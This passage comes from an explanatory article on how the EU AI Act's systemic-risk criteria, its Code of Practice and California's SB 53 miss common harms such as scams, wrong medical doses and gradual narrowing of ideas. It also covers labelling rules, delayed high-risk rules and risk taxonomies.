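The framework also covers slow changes, including effects on employment, dependence on human-like chatbots, and information bubbles that narrow what people see. But including a risk in the framework doesn't by itself oblige anyone to act on it, and grading a system by its setting and scale doesn't reveal undiscovered faults. From the grade, a regulator would know that the dosing assistant deserves close inspection, but not which combination of disease and drug to check.

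### What the categories leave out

The European criteria show most clearly how a common harm can fail to count. One reasonable way to apply them is:

| Characteristic | The hospitals' wrong dose | Many small scams | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Essential:* specific to the most advanced models | No | Usually not | Probably |
| *Essential:* significant impact on the EU market | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
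| *Essential:* can spread at scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grows with capability | No | Partly | Yes |
| Grows with reach | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Faster than the response | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Sets off other risks | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Hard to reverse | For injured patients | Often | Yes |
| A few actors can cause great harm | Arguably | Partly | Yes |

Scams meet most of the EU's criteria for systemic risk. Europol's estimate of EU losses from cyber-enabled fraud is large enough to matter to the market, whatever AI's share of it. But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced models, and scams fail this test because a cheap model can write a convincing message. When free models gain an ability that only frontier models had, many more criminals can use it, but its risks become harder to classify as systemic under the EU's definition.

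The Code partly protects its four named risks from this problem, because signatories must always consider them. A signatory can still skip the outside evaluation if its new model is no more dangerous than an acceptable older one. This saves effort when one more ordinary model adds little danger, but it also means nobody has to assess the combined effect of many such models.

Other parts of the AI Act cover some of the risks that the category misses. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and companies have had to label deepfakes. A criminal running a scam will ignore both rules. Machine-readable marks could help banks and websites detect a fake when the criminal uses a tool that adds them. Labels also don't eliminate slow effects on opinion. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that AI messages can still persuade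 people who know they came from AI.

The dosing assistant may fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover safety components of products such as medical devices. The EU postponed those rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's summary, they will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. If the assistant keeps giving about 100 wrong doses a year, it will give roughly 170 more between December 2026 and that date.

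None of these laws obviously covers a gradual narrowing of ideas or loss of skill. Neither harm involves a single incident that California could count. In Europe, a company could identify either one as a risk to society as a whole, but it would have to show that the harm came specifically from the most advanced models and then choose to test for it. The company has little reason to do so, particularly if customers like the product.

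Researchers have tried to map such gaps across many laws. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 company policies, and found 314 distinct categories of risk. Their taxonomy, AIR 2024, predates the final Code and SB 53, so it now mainly records how varied the rules were before governments began to settle on a few frontier dangers. More recently, researchers at MIT and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology have used language models to sort hundreds of governance documents under Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy.

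These maps are useful for finding subjects that almost no law mentions, but they can make protection look broader than it is. The Code mentions non-human welfare, mental health and discrimination, so a researcher who searched only for those words would count all three as covered. But a company can comply with the Code without running a full evaluation for any of them if it has considered them and concluded that they are not systemic risks (EU) of its model.
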